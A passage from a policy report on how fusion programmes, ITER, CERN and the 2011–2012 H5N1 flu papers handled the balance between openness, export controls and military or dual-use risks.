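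Some countries remained reluctant to work together even after results were published. That same year, CERN and Euratom, the European Community's new atomic energy organisation, considered setting up a joint fusion study group. Curli found that Britain resisted because it did not want to share its privileged arrangements with the United States or work with partners who were far behind. Switzerland and Sweden, both neutral, feared that the public would connect CERN with the hydrogen bomb. CERN instead set up its own group, which included scientists from Euratom's member countries, but Euratom itself could only send observers.

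### Inertial fusion stayed secret

The 1958 decision also made an exception for any device that used fusion reactions and had a weapons application, which would remain classified. This made little difference to energy research at the time, but in the following decade scientists began pursuing inertial fusion, which uses lasers or particle beams instead of magnets. The beams heat the surface of a small fuel capsule, the outer layer flies off, and the rest implodes. If the fuel becomes dense and hot enough, it fuses before it can fly apart.

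A hydrogen bomb also works by compressing fusion fuel, using energy from a fission bomb. Experiments that compress fuel capsules can therefore test some of the calculations that weapon designers use. In 1964 the Atomic Energy Commission ruled that laser research would be classified if the laser's power exceeded 100 gigawatts or its pulses carried more than one kilojoule. Any use of a laser to ignite deuterium and tritium would be classified whatever the power. The Commission's *WNP-28 Classification Bulletin* (1969) then based classification on the method used. Work that confined plasma only with electromagnetic fields was open, while most work that compressed it with the inertia of surrounding material was secret.

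American officials at Geneva had said that ideas about fusion should never again be "born classified". Yet a physicist who wanted to generate electricity with laser fusion now faced restrictions that a colleague pursuing the same goal with tokamaks did not, because laser fusion needed physics that was also useful for bombs.

The government relaxed these restrictions slowly. In 1972 it released the idea of using a laser to implode a simple pellet of uniform material, and in 1974 it released work on pellets with several layers. In 1979 it acknowledged that in some experiments the beam's energy became radiation, which compressed a separate piece of fuel. A hydrogen bomb works in a similar way. Until 1990 the government would not release even basic facts about the small radiation chambers, such as the positions of their holes.

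The main change came in December 1993, when the Energy Department released most information about laboratory capsules that were less than a centimetre across and absorbed under 10 megajoules. It did the same for chambers whose radiation reached no more than 350 electronvolts, or roughly four million degrees. Information about capsules that contained fissile material or imitated particular weapons remained secret, as did some data on how materials absorb radiation and most results from classified computer codes. A scientist could therefore publish an experiment but might still have to withhold the best calculation of why it worked.

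Physics Today's *Veil of secrecy is lifted from parts of Livermore's laser fusion program* (1994) describes the relief of researchers in Japan, Germany and elsewhere, who could at last see detailed results from Nova, then the most powerful laser in fusion research. When it announced the declassification, the Department of Energy pointed out that scientists abroad were already publishing their own work. The American, British and Canadian delegates at the 1948 declassification conference had expected this to happen to any scientific secret, and with inertial fusion it took about three decades.

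### The ITER Agreement

ITER is an experimental tokamak that 33 countries are building at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France. Its seven members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, which represents the European Union's countries. They signed the ITER Agreement in Paris in November 2006, and it has been in force since October 2007. The agreement's text appears with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). ITER's purpose is to demonstrate that fusion power is scientifically and technologically feasible "for peaceful purposes".

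Members contribute to ITER largely by building parts of the machine. Each member has a domestic agency that orders components from that member's companies and laboratories and delivers them to the ITER Organization in France. This spreads industrial experience among the members, but it also requires companies to fit their components to parts from other countries, whose makers they may regard as competitors.

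Article 10 of the ITER Agreement commits the ITER Organization and its members to the "widest appropriate dissemination" of what they generate under it. The ITER Organization must publish its scientific results or otherwise make them widely available, after a reasonable time for obtaining patents or similar protection. It must treat all members equally, so it cannot give Europe a result and withhold it from China. However, the word "appropriate" leaves room for restriction, and the firm duty to publish covers the organisation's scientific results, not every drawing that a member's contractors produce.

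An annex covers intellectual property in much more detail. It defines background intellectual property as whatever a member had before the Agreement or develops outside it, and generated intellectual property as whatever a member creates under it.

| What a member contributes | Public fusion research | Commercial fusion | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated intellectual property | Must give all members and the ITER Organization an irrevocable, royalty-free licence | Must offer members a licence on terms at least as good as outsiders receive, and may charge for it | Encouraged to make commercial arrangements |
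| Background intellectual property in an ITER component, if the project needs it | Must give the same royalty-free licence, which members can pass on to their research institutes and universities | Must use best efforts to offer the component or a licence on reasonable terms | Encouraged to offer it |
| Background know-how and trade secrets in an ITER component, if the project needs them | Must let the ITER Organization use them for the machine; must use best efforts to sell other members a licence or the finished item | Must use best efforts to offer the component or a licence on reasonable terms | Encouraged to offer them |

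A Japanese company that invents a better magnet joint for ITER can own the patent, but it cannot stop a public laboratory in Russia from using the joint in fusion research or charge for that use. If a Russian company later wants the joint for a commercial fusion plant, the Japanese company must offer a licence but can ask for payment. If the Russian company wants it for a medical scanner, the two can negotiate, but the Japanese company does not have to grant a licence.

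Confidential background information receives more protection. The owner must let the ITER Organization use whatever it needs to build, operate, maintain and repair the machine, including manuals and training materials. The owner marks the information as confidential and hands it over under an agreement that limits its use to those purposes. If the organisation misuses the information, it must pay compensation. The other members have no right to see a trade secret merely because the organisation has it, and their public research programmes may have to buy a finished component without learning how to make it.

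The annex gives this protection only to background information. Know-how that a company generates on an ITER contract falls under the general duty to license, even if it is unpublished. Companies therefore have a reason to develop their most valuable methods outside the project, or to claim that they did. According to ITER's *Intellectual property*, contractors must declare their background property while negotiating the contract, which should make such claims harder to invent later. ITER has separate boards to handle intellectual property and oversee publication. The United States applied the same terms to Oak Ridge, one of its main laboratories, by adding the *Annex of Information and Intellectual Property* to the laboratory's operating contract.

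ITER members can usually sublicense what they obtain only within their own territory, and the ITER Council, on which all seven sit, must agree unanimously on the rules for licensing outsiders. Like the Quebec Agreement, these rules give each partner some control over what the others share. The ITER rules are less restrictive because scientific publication is the normal outcome and members can still use technology they develop independently.

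Article 20 allows members to use material, equipment and technology that they generate or receive under the Agreement "solely for peaceful purposes", and prohibits them from transferring any of it to a third party for nuclear weapons or another non-peaceful purpose. These restrictions do not affect technology that a member acquires or develops outside the Agreement, so the United States and Russia did not have to separate their own weapons laboratories from fusion research to join.

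The non-proliferation article of the ITER Agreement does not provide for inspectors. Members must take "appropriate measures" and consult one another about problems, and the Council sets a common non-proliferation policy. The Council can also propose ITER technology for international export control lists, but only if all members agree. If one member accused another of military use, they would have to try consultation and then mediation, and could go to arbitration only if both agreed. The accuser would also find it hard to prove that a weapons engineer had learned something from ITER instead of discovering it independently.

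The most important provision for sensitive results is the fifth paragraph of Article 20, under which nothing in the Agreement requires a member to transfer material, equipment or technology "contrary to national export control or related laws". The annex is part of the Agreement, so this also applies to the duty to license. A member may have a royalty-free licence to use an invention but be unable to obtain the controlled technical details that would make the licence useful.

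### Moving tritium technology from Los Alamos to France

Tritium shows how these rules work together. It is radioactive, scarce and necessary for the most promising fusion reaction, and a few grams of it increase the power of a nuclear warhead. ITER will burn a small fraction of the tritium it injects, so the tritium plant must recover the rest from the exhaust and reuse it.

The United States is supplying ITER's exhaust processing system. US ITER's *Tokamak Exhaust Processing System* (2026) describes six sealed 35-cubic-metre gloveboxes with three kilometres of piping. The system will recycle about 100 kilograms of tritium a year, counting the same gas each time it passes through. It must separate the hydrogen isotopes from other gases, leaving less than one part per million of impurities. Europe is responsible for the next stage, which separates the isotopes from one another, and South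 Korea for storing the fuel. American engineers therefore have to exchange technical information with foreign colleagues to design their part.

The expertise came from laboratories with long experience of weapons work. Los Alamos had studied tritium processing for fusion since the 1970s and worked on the conceptual design. Taylor (2023) reports in *ITER Tokamak Exhaust Processing (TEP)* that Savannah River National Laboratory now leads the development. The laboratory belongs to a South Carolina site whose reactors once produced tritium for American bombs.

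The laboratories needed to know which export rules applied before they could send designs abroad, so they asked the Commerce Department. In October 2007, the department classified the exhaust system's equipment and the technology for developing and using it as EAR99, the category for items that are subject to American export law but not on the control list. The decision took two days. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ITER Export Control Awareness Information* (2012) reproduces it.

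EAR99 items often need no licence, but Los Alamos obtained one for this technology, possibly because of who would receive it. Oak Ridge warned suppliers that some of the ITER partners' technical representatives had links to institutions that the Commerce Department considered a concern, and that stricter rules applied to them. An item that an American laboratory could send to most foreign engineers without a licence might still need one before these representatives could see it.

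The rest of the tritium plant was more sensitive. American export controls listed facilities for handling tritium, powerful refrigeration units that cooled hydrogen to 23 kelvin or below, and systems that stored hydrogen isotopes in metal hydrides. *Export Control Requirements for Tritium Processing Design and R&D* (Hollis and Maynard, 2017), a guide for Los Alamos staff, describes two licences that the laboratory held, one for technology concerning the ITER fuel cycle and another for studying hazards across the tritium plant. Both covered the ITER Organization, all the member countries and their technical representatives.

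The US government licensed its laboratories to share controlled tritium technology with ITER, whose members included China, Russia, Japan, South Korea and India. Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons, and India has tested them but never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The licences covered only particular technologies for the ITER machine, and the laboratories had to restrict information to the people and organisations that the licences approved.

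Hollis and Maynard warned that the two controlled categories would "pose an issue" for researchers who wanted to publish. Researchers could publish their work and discuss it with foreign colleagues if the agency funding it documented that it was fundamental research under NSDD-189, the 1985 presidential directive, and approved its release. For work that ITER or the American project office funded directly, they could use ITER's own export control review. Hollis and Maynard found that this review had allowed many research activities to be published without restriction.

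A researcher could therefore explain in a journal how a palladium membrane separates hydrogen from other gases, while the manufacturer kept secret how the membrane was made. Oak Ridge described a similar boundary, in which already published design information was free of export control, but improvements to the design and "production know-how" could be controlled.

When the system reaches France, the ITER Organization will have the equipment and the right to the information needed to run and repair it. Other members will be able to use the project's inventions in their own public research. But the United States may refuse to share technical details if its export laws forbid it, and an American supplier may keep its earlier trade secrets from other members as long as it tries to offer them a licence or the finished item. The ITER Organization or a partner may also need American permission to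 re-export the technology to another country.

Classifying the system took two days, but obtaining the licences, checking publications and keeping records continued for years. The licence for the exhaust system expired in February 2019, and the other two expired in early 2021. Each renewal lets a government reconsider its partners, even if the Agreement has not changed.

### Russia and China since 2022

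Russia remained a member of ITER after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The ITER Agreement has allowed any member except Euratom, the host, to withdraw since 2017, but it has no procedure for suspending or expelling a member. Adding one would need the approval of every member, including the one the others wanted to remove.

Russia also continued to build its share of the machine. A large ring-shaped magnet left St Petersburg in November 2022 and reached the site early the next year. ITER could not easily replace such a component, because each member makes parts that fit only this machine. The project therefore kept working with Russia, whereas CERN ended its cooperation agreement with the country in 2024.

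National governments could still restrict what they sent. In 2022 the United States began to require licences for exporting anything on its control list to Russia, and it later extended the requirement to many goods not on the list. Article 20 allowed this without a decision by the ITER Council. The three Los Alamos licences had expired before the invasion, so they are not evidence of what American laboratories shared with Russia afterwards. Governments rarely publish their licensing decisions, and the arrival of a magnet from Russia does not show that controlled information was being sent to Russia.

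China's role in ITER has grown despite its rivalry with the United States. In 2019, a consortium led by a Chinese engineering company won the contract to assemble the core of the machine, and in 2024 it won another major assembly contract. Chinese engineers therefore handle components from other countries and learn how they fit together, but this work does not entitle them to the trade secrets behind each part.

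The Agreement makes it difficult to use membership as a sanction. A member that leaves must still pay its contribution to construction. It keeps the licences it has already received, and the remaining members keep their licences to its inventions. The licence rules protect the project from suddenly losing technology if relations deteriorate, but they also prevent members from taking back knowledge from a country they no longer trust. While Russia and China remain members, each can block decisions that require unanimity, such as admitting a new country or appointing a director-general.

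### How much ITER's members really share

Supporters of international science often cite ITER as proof that rivals can share sensitive technology. The tritium licences are stronger evidence of this than the shared plasma physics. Plasma physics had been open for almost fifty years when the members signed the Agreement, and weapon designers had no particular need for a tokamak. Tritium processing was useful to a weapons programme, yet the United States licensed some of that technology to the entire project.

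ITER's members did not have to agree on how to share the most dangerous parts of fusion research. Governments had excluded weapons applications from the 1958 declassification, and ITER uses magnetic confinement, which avoids most of the weapons physics in inertial fusion. Each government could apply its own export laws to the sensitive technology that remained. The ITER Agreement coordinates these decisions only loosely and gives the ITER Organization no power to order a member to release a controlled drawing, even if engineers elsewhere need it.

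Sharing was also easier because profit was a distant prospect. ITER will not sell electricity, and in 2006 no member had a commercial fusion industry to protect. The annex's sharing terms are broadest for publicly funded research, where the members are furthest from competing, and weaker for building power plants. Private companies are now trying to build such plants before ITER is finished. A company that expects to sell reactors within a few years has more reason to protect its methods than the national laboratories had when they negotiated the annex, and it can develop those methods without joining the project.

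## CERN: open publication and a ban on military work

CERN is a particle physics laboratory on the border between Switzerland and France. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954, and about 12,000 outside researchers from more than 100 countries now take part in its projects. Its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), accelerates protons around a 27-kilometre ring and collides them so that physicists can study the particles produced. ITER's members promised to use the technology they share only for peaceful purposes, but CERN's founders restricted the laboratory itself, which may not do military work and must make its results available to everyone.

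### The Convention

Under Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its theoretical and experimental results or make them generally available in some other way.

The rules support each other. A defence ministry has little reason to pay for a result that its rivals will read at the same time, and a laboratory that does no military work has few reasons to keep secrets. But neither rule stops an army from using what CERN publishes. Even the French text of the Convention, under which CERN "refrains from any activity for military purposes", covers only CERN's own activities. John Ellis, a theoretical physicist at King's College London, prefers the French text and discusses it in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann,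 Amaldi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays that argues for keeping public research civilian.

Article III commits member governments to help CERN by exchanging people and technical information, but each can withhold any information whose release it considers contrary to its security. Britain, which had tested its first atomic bomb nine months before the signing, could therefore join without opening its weapons laboratories to anyone.

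The rules are also hard to change. CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government, and amending the Convention requires written acceptance from every member state. A single government could therefore keep the ban on military work even if all the others wanted to drop it.

### Why the founders did not want a reactor

In 1950 high-energy physics was not yet clearly separate from the rest of nuclear research, which people associated with bombs, power stations and state secrets. That June the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed at a UNESCO meeting in Florence that European countries pool their money to build research centres, starting with accelerators. His model was Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, a joint venture of nine universities. Brookhaven was building a research reactor as well as an accelerator, and many Europeans assumed their laboratory would have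 both.

Rabi firmly opposed a reactor. According to the historian John Krige (Physics Today, 2004), he thought it would link the laboratory to atomic power, and that governments would then put their national interests and their private nuclear dealings with the United States ahead of the joint project. Krige writes in *CERN's early history revisited* that the reactor the French were promoting would have excluded West Germany. The Allies had banned Germany from building reactors or doing applied nuclear physics, and Rabi and the US State Department wanted to bring German physicists back into European science.

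Krige also describes what the United States stood to gain. President Truman had recently backed the hydrogen bomb, and American weapons laboratories were calling physicists back, so it was useful to have Europeans do the basic research. An open laboratory would also let American scientists learn informally how capable their foreign colleagues were, including those in the Soviet Union. François de Rose, a French diplomat who helped to found CERN, remembered a different motive. He wrote in *Origins* that governments had imposed secrecy on nuclear physics after Hiroshima, and the founders wanted to restore "complete freedom of communication" (de Rose, 2014). Both accounts can be right, because an open laboratory served American policy as well as European science.

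CERN's advisers applied the same thinking to fusion in the late 1950s. *Fusion divided* (2024) describes how CERN's director-general, Cornelis Bakker, saw plasma physics as a way to keep engineers after they finished the laboratory's first large accelerator. Edoardo Amaldi, who chaired the advisory committee, argued that a study could exclude practical applications. The committee then agreed to the joint group with Euratom that several governments later resisted.

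CERN could promise to publish everything because its founders had already excluded research on the subjects that governments most wanted to keep secret. The proposed "CERN for AI" would work in a field much closer to military and commercial use.

### How a large collaboration releases a result

Most of the physics at CERN comes from collaborations between universities and laboratories. The two largest, ATLAS and CMS, each have about 3,000 scientists and run a building-sized detector at the LHC. Nearly everyone in a collaboration signs its papers, so thousands of people have an interest in getting them right.

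CMS described its procedure in 2011. A physicist who wants to analyze the data proposes a topic to the leaders of a working group, such as the one on the Higgs boson. If the leaders agree, they add the topic to a database that every member can search, so others can see the work under way and offer to join. The physicists doing the analysis must show their work to the whole collaboration at least a week before a "pre-approval" meeting, where colleagues question them, sometimes heatedly. A review committee of about three people then supervises the analysis.

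Once the authors have answered the committee's questions, CMS announces an approval talk two weeks ahead and freezes the documents so that everyone reads the same version. After the talk, the committee either approves the analysis or asks for more work. If the physics is ready but the paper is not, CMS can release a summary for conferences. Everyone who will sign the paper may comment on the draft. The authors, the committee and others then go through the whole text together. CMS then sends the paper to a journal, where anonymous referees review it again.

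Members of CMS start signing its papers a year after they join and stop a year after they leave. A physicist who spent years building part of the detector therefore gets credit for results that someone else worked out from its data.

The collaboration's thousandth paper shows what the reviewers look for. Hannsjörg Weber and his colleagues were searching for collisions that produce three heavy particles, W or Z bosons, at once. They did not look at the decisive data until reviewers had approved their method, so that hopes of a discovery could not influence it. They later reworked the paper after comments from physicists in other specialities showed them that readers could misinterpret the result. Boaz Klima, who chaired the publications committee, said in Symmetry's *Behind the scenes of the CMS experiment’s 1000th paper* that mistakes would "jeopardize the reputations of thousands of scientists".

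CMS describes no step at which anyone considers whether a result could help to build a weapon. This omission is reasonable for papers on W bosons, which have no known military use. Experimental physics papers with a CERN author also need approval from CERN's research director or the head of the department, according to CERN's *Open Access to Publications*. A manager could use this step to stop a sensitive paper, but CERN presents it as a routine part of publishing.

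Finished papers are free to read. ATLAS adopted open access in 2007, according to its public policies. CERN requires it for all peer-reviewed research articles by its authors, normally under a licence that lets anyone reuse the text with credit. CERN says an international consortium automatically makes high-energy physics papers in 11 leading journals free to read.

The data come out more slowly. In December 2020, the four main LHC collaborations agreed to release the data physicists need for research about five years after collecting them, and the full dataset by the time each experiment closes (CERN, 2020). ATLAS releases 25% of the data from each run five years after the run ends, and made its first release for research in 2024, according to ATLAS's *CERN Open Data Policy*. The delay gives the people who built and ran the detectors time to use the data first. The collaborations do not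 plan to release the raw data, because they agree that outsiders would find them useless (CERN, 2023). CERN's tiers of access resemble those Microsoft and its partners used for protein designs, but depend on credit and usefulness instead of danger.

### Where dual use enters

CERN's equipment has more military potential than its physics. Collisions at the LHC produce enough radiation to ruin ordinary chips, so engineers design electronics that can survive it. Satellites and some missiles also need radiation-resistant electronics, which is why export control lists include certain radiation-hardened circuits. CERN tested a complete small satellite, CELESTA, at its CHARM irradiation facility. Its Medipix detector chips have gone into medical scanners (CERN, 2019), but chips that register individual particles can also help soldiers identify radioactive material. Software that finds rare events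 in enormous amounts of data could be used for surveillance.

Accelerator expertise is an older concern. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* argues that CERN became a world leader in technologies relevant to electromagnetic isotope separation, the method used in calutrons, and that its openness made it "an ideal place" to learn about them. This is plausible for general expertise, but the United States had itself released much of the calutron technology in 1953, so CERN was far from the only source.

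For its experiments, CERN also keeps some thorium, uranium and plutonium, which it can count and lock up, unlike a published design. Non-proliferation treaties bind states, so they do not apply to CERN directly, but it helps the Swiss and French authorities meet their obligations to the IAEA. CERN's first Nuclear Safeguards Policy put this practice in writing and committed the organisation to justifying and minimising any use of nuclear material. CERN was still drafting the detailed procedures when it announced the policy.

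### Licences, open software and AI

CERN transfers technology to companies as well as publishing it. Its *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020) prohibits transfer "for military applications" and gives dissemination priority over revenue when the two conflict. Staff who invent something with commercial potential are supposed to tell CERN's technology transfer experts before making it public, and the experts decide within four weeks whether to seek a patent. Until then, anyone who discusses the invention with CERN has to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

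This short period of secrecy also matters for the military rule, because the openness rule makes it harder to enforce. CERN's *Technology Scouting and Promotion to Contract* explains that a contract can prohibit military use, whereas "a mere publication" cannot. If CERN patents a detector and licenses it to a company, it can write the prohibition into the licence and could hold the company accountable for breaking it. A weapons manufacturer can read a published design without agreeing to any terms.

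CERN often recommends releasing its software under an open-source licence, because most of its programs include open-source components and many have authors at other institutes. CERN's *Policy on Software Dissemination* (2017) acknowledges in a note that the owner of such software cannot decide how people use it, and that CERN therefore cannot enforce its clause against military use. CERN also cannot revoke an open-source licence later. The policy's reasons for choosing a proprietary licence include interest from a commercial partner and the risk that non-experts will produce versions that harm CERN, but not military potential.

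CERN extended the civil rule to AI in November 2025. The last of its nine general principles for AI is that "any use of AI at CERN must be for non-military purposes only". CERN says that "use" includes development and deployment, and that the principles apply to staff and to anyone else who uses its computing facilities. A visiting physicist therefore may not train a targeting system on CERN's computers. But if CERN releases a model for finding unusual patterns in data as open-source software, the principle does not cover an army's use of a copy elsewhere.

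CERN's AI strategy for 2026–2030 is slightly more guarded. CERN says it will favour open-source software and open datasets "while protecting critical assets and data". It also plans to support partnerships that strengthen its member states' technological competitiveness and sovereignty. These aims could conflict with openness if CERN developed an AI method that its members wanted to keep from competitors.

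### Partners with military ties

CERN can control whom it works with more easily than who reads its papers. Its cooperation agreements with non-member countries require them to use the results only for non-military purposes, and the agreements for individual experiments have similar terms. Ellis recalls a visit to a possible partner that went well until the hosts mentioned that they worked on military lasers. On another occasion, CERN ended discussions with an institute seeking a partnership after discovering that it worked on ballistic missiles.

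Some of CERN's partners do military and civilian research on the same campus. CERN works only with the civilian researchers, and only if a fence separates the two groups. Ellis admits it is difficult to check whether every outside scientist respects the rule. A fence also does little to stop a physicist from explaining a new detector to a military colleague outside work.

Ellis believes that CERN has always applied its rule strictly. Gsponer and Hurni disagree in *Antimatter weapons (1946-1986)*. They point out that the US Air Force sponsored the leader of the team that first trapped antiprotons, the antimatter counterparts of protons, at CERN in 1986, and that physicists from Los Alamos were preparing similar experiments there. Officially, the visitors had come to do fundamental research, but Gsponer and Hurni suspected other motives, partly because the Americans had withdrawn from a conference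 on antimatter energy shortly beforehand without a convincing explanation.

The withdrawal is weak evidence of a military purpose, and the Air Force also pays for basic physics. But the case shows that CERN's rule can allow a military-sponsored experiment if the experiment itself counts as fundamental science. A stricter rule would also consider who is paying and why.

### Russia and Belarus after 2022

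Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 also tested CERN's openness. Russian institutes had helped build the LHC's detectors, and their scientists were entitled to sign the papers. Some members of the collaborations refused to be listed beside institutes whose leaders had supported the war, while others did not want to deny colleagues credit for their work. From March 2022 the four main LHC experiments posted new papers online without author lists and withheld the final versions from journals.

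In early 2023 they reached a compromise. Papers would list Russian and Belarusian scientists by name, with a personal identification number, but would replace the name of each scientist's institute with a note that it had a cooperation agreement with CERN. Physicists everywhere could read the results throughout the dispute. Young researchers probably suffered most, because they needed published papers with their names on them to apply for jobs.

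The CERN Council, which represents the member states, had condemned the invasion and decided at the end of 2023 not to renew the cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus when they expired in 2024. Altmann and colleagues argue that this broke with a practice CERN had kept even during the Cold War. The only earlier exclusion they identify, that of Serbia and Montenegro in 1993, followed a mandatory UN Security Council decision. They warn that CERN lost expertise and that some excluded scientists may now turn to military research, but they give no figures for how many have.

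CERN kept its link with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, near Moscow, under restrictive conditions. JINR is an international organisation with its own member states, and it too declares that its results may be used only for peaceful purposes. Some cooperation with scientists working in Russia could therefore continue after CERN's agreement with Russia ended. The legal distinction between JINR and Russia is clear, but it is less convincing as a security measure because JINR's laboratories are on Russian soil.

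The exclusion ended Russian institutes' participation in the experiments and their early access to data and unpublished discussions. They can still read the papers and download the data that the collaborations release. CERN can use membership to express disapproval of a government, but its publication rule prevents it from withholding its results from that government.

### Does a civil-only rule prevent military use?

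CERN's ban is an early example of a civil clause, a commitment by a research institution to work only for civilian and peaceful purposes. The Technical University of Berlin adopted one in 1946 under the Allied occupation, because its predecessor had worked on the V-2 rocket. The Science Council of Japan renounced research for war in 1950. More than 70 German universities and research institutions now have civil clauses, but political support for them has weakened. In 2024, Bavaria passed a law that prohibits civil clauses and pushes its universities to cooperate with the army.

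Opponents of civil clauses argue that armies can use civilian research whether or not the researchers want them to. *Making the most of EU research and innovation investments*, an EU report, calls civilian research "critical in building military strength" and recommends closer links with defence. If a civilian laboratory refuses to take part, defence researchers can still develop its published results, probably in secret and without advice from the people who understand them best. A committee set up by Germany's main research funder and its national academy of sciences also found that civil clauses are too narrow to deal with dual-use research because they concentrate on military projects. Civilian experiments can be dangerous without any military involvement.

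Supporters accept part of this. Jürgen Scheffran of Hamburg University writes in the collection by Altmann and colleagues that civil clauses cannot stop civilian research from having military relevance, but can raise the barriers to military work. Ellis makes a stronger case from CERN's history. Its distance from the military helped it host teams from India and Pakistan, Israel and Palestine, and Iran and the United States. These countries would have found it much harder to work together in a laboratory that also served one side's army. CERN's experience supports the civil rule mainly as a way to bring rivals into the same project. There is little evidence that the rule has kept useful technology from armed forces.

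In June 2024 the directors of DESY, an accelerator laboratory in Hamburg that works closely with CERN, opened a discussion about whether to allow military research, and opponents started a petition. Alexander Glazov, a physicist at DESY, warns that secrecy would restrict access to its machines and discourage foreign partners from investing. Russia paid about 27% of the construction costs of the European XFEL, an X-ray laser that DESY operates. Ellis thinks CERN could perhaps keep working with DESY if a fence divided DESY's campus, but fears that DESY would change irreversibly for the worse.

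## The H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011–2012

In 2011 two teams of virologists found that the H5N1 bird flu virus could become able to spread through the air between mammals. The details most useful for watching for a pandemic were also the most useful for causing one. The papers were international from the start. An American agency had funded both, one team worked in the Netherlands, and each team submitted its paper to a foreign journal.

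H5N1 began infecting people in 1997. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. The true death rate may be lower, because doctors are more likely to test people who are seriously ill. Gounder notes in *Fauci hearing fact-check* that all 45 Americans reported by October 2024 to have been infected after contact with animals had mild illness. Nearly all the patients WHO had counted caught the virus from poultry, and in 2011 nobody knew whether it could ever spread easily from person to person.

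### Two laboratories and one funder

Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, working with the University of Tokyo. Both teams used ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research, and each found genetic changes that let a modified H5N1 virus pass through the air between ferrets in separate cages.

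Kawaoka's virus did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against it. Fouchier's virus spread less readily than seasonal flu, and none of the ferrets that caught it through the air died. These findings were somewhat reassuring, but neither team could tell from ferrets how the viruses would behave in people.

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), funded both projects. The Rotterdam laboratory therefore had to follow American rules as well as Dutch ones, and American inspectors visited it in February 2011. The Dutch government's letter to parliament, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), explains that Dutch officials had checked whether the experiments would be safe for people and the environment, but had not considered whether the research was desirable or whether it should be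 published.

NIH had reviewed the proposals too, but it had no specific check for dual-use problems at the time, as White House science adviser John Holdren later told a congressman. Fouchier knew about the issue, having sat on the advisory board for a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity in 2007. But the code offered only general guidance, with no way to decide whether to do a particular experiment. No one with authority asked about publication until after the results existed.

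### The advice to withhold details, and its reversal

Fouchier described his findings in general terms at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted the paper to *Science*, an American journal. Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*, a British journal. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of 23 outside experts, to review both manuscripts.

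AFP (2011) reported that the board voted unanimously to recommend that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) announced the advice on 20 December and described it as non-binding. The board had never before recommended withholding part of a paper. In 2005 it had supported open publication of research that reconstructed the 1918 pandemic flu virus.

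The authors agreed under protest to redact their papers. The journals would consider publishing the shortened versions only if researchers and health officials who needed the missing details could get them. On 20 January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible. They extended it, and it lasted about a year. The pause gave governments time to discuss future experiments, but the two manuscripts still needed a decision.

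In a statement of 30 December 2011, reproduced by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy (2012), WHO expressed concern that the new research could undermine the framework its members had agreed on that year for sharing flu viruses and the benefits of research on them. Countries that had supplied bird flu samples might reasonably ask why they should keep sending them if they could not see the results.

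At the request of the Netherlands and the United States, WHO brought flu and public health experts and representatives of the two journals to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. They concluded that redacted papers would add nothing useful and that full publication was preferable. Before publication, they wanted a plan to explain the research to the public and a review of its safety and security, and they wanted the moratorium to continue until both were done.

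The Dutch government pointed out that nobody at the Geneva meeting was an expert in security or weapons proliferation, and called for a separate assessment of those risks. A *New York Times* editorial complained that participants with a stake in publication had dominated the meeting. They included the researchers, the journals and countries that had contributed viruses. WHO's conclusion was good evidence of what flu specialists thought they needed, but weaker evidence of the risk of misuse.

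The American board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, unpublished data on the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board also voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

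The change came partly because Fouchier had clarified that his virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways. The majority concluded that the mutations in the papers did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority thought that the virus in Fouchier's revised manuscript appeared to be as harmful as the original strain, and that the paper would help someone misuse the research in the near term.

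Michael Osterholm, one of the six, accused officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to get the board to reverse itself, CIDRAP News reported in *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. Osterholm directs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP News. NIH replied that it had wanted a rigorous review of the new data, the health implications and the latest security information, according to CIDRAP News.

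Emails released by the US senator Paul (2026), a critic of Anthony Fauci, provide some evidence on this dispute. Fauci, who ran the institute that funded the research, wrote in early March that "essentially no one" on the board had understood how mild the airborne infections were. He told the director of NIH that they were not asking the board to change its mind. In another email, he warned a colleague that flu research had "a very serious problem" if the board did not. Fauci clearly hoped for a reversal, but the emails do not show that he arranged the meeting to produce one. NIH accepted the board's new advice on 20 April.

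### Why limited sharing failed

The December plan depended on a middle option between publication and secrecy, in which journals would print the conclusions and approved scientists would receive the rest. Fauci told AFP that researchers would have access "if their credentials are appropriate", and stressed that this was different from classification. But the government had promised this system before anyone had built it.

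The day before the announcement, NIH official Amy Patterson emailed her colleagues a table of urgent tasks. The email is among those Paul released. NIH was to set up secure distribution for the two papers immediately, but Patterson was unsure whether it was also supposed to bring the other agencies together. The table had three question marks in place of a lead agency for a system for handling later papers.

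Choosing recipients would have been difficult. Scientists who tracked bird flu worked in many countries, including poor ones with frequent outbreaks, and vaccine developers also had a claim to the information. No organisation had the authority to decide whose need was legitimate or whether a laboratory abroad was trustworthy. If the United States had made the decisions alone, other governments could have suspected it of favouring its allies.

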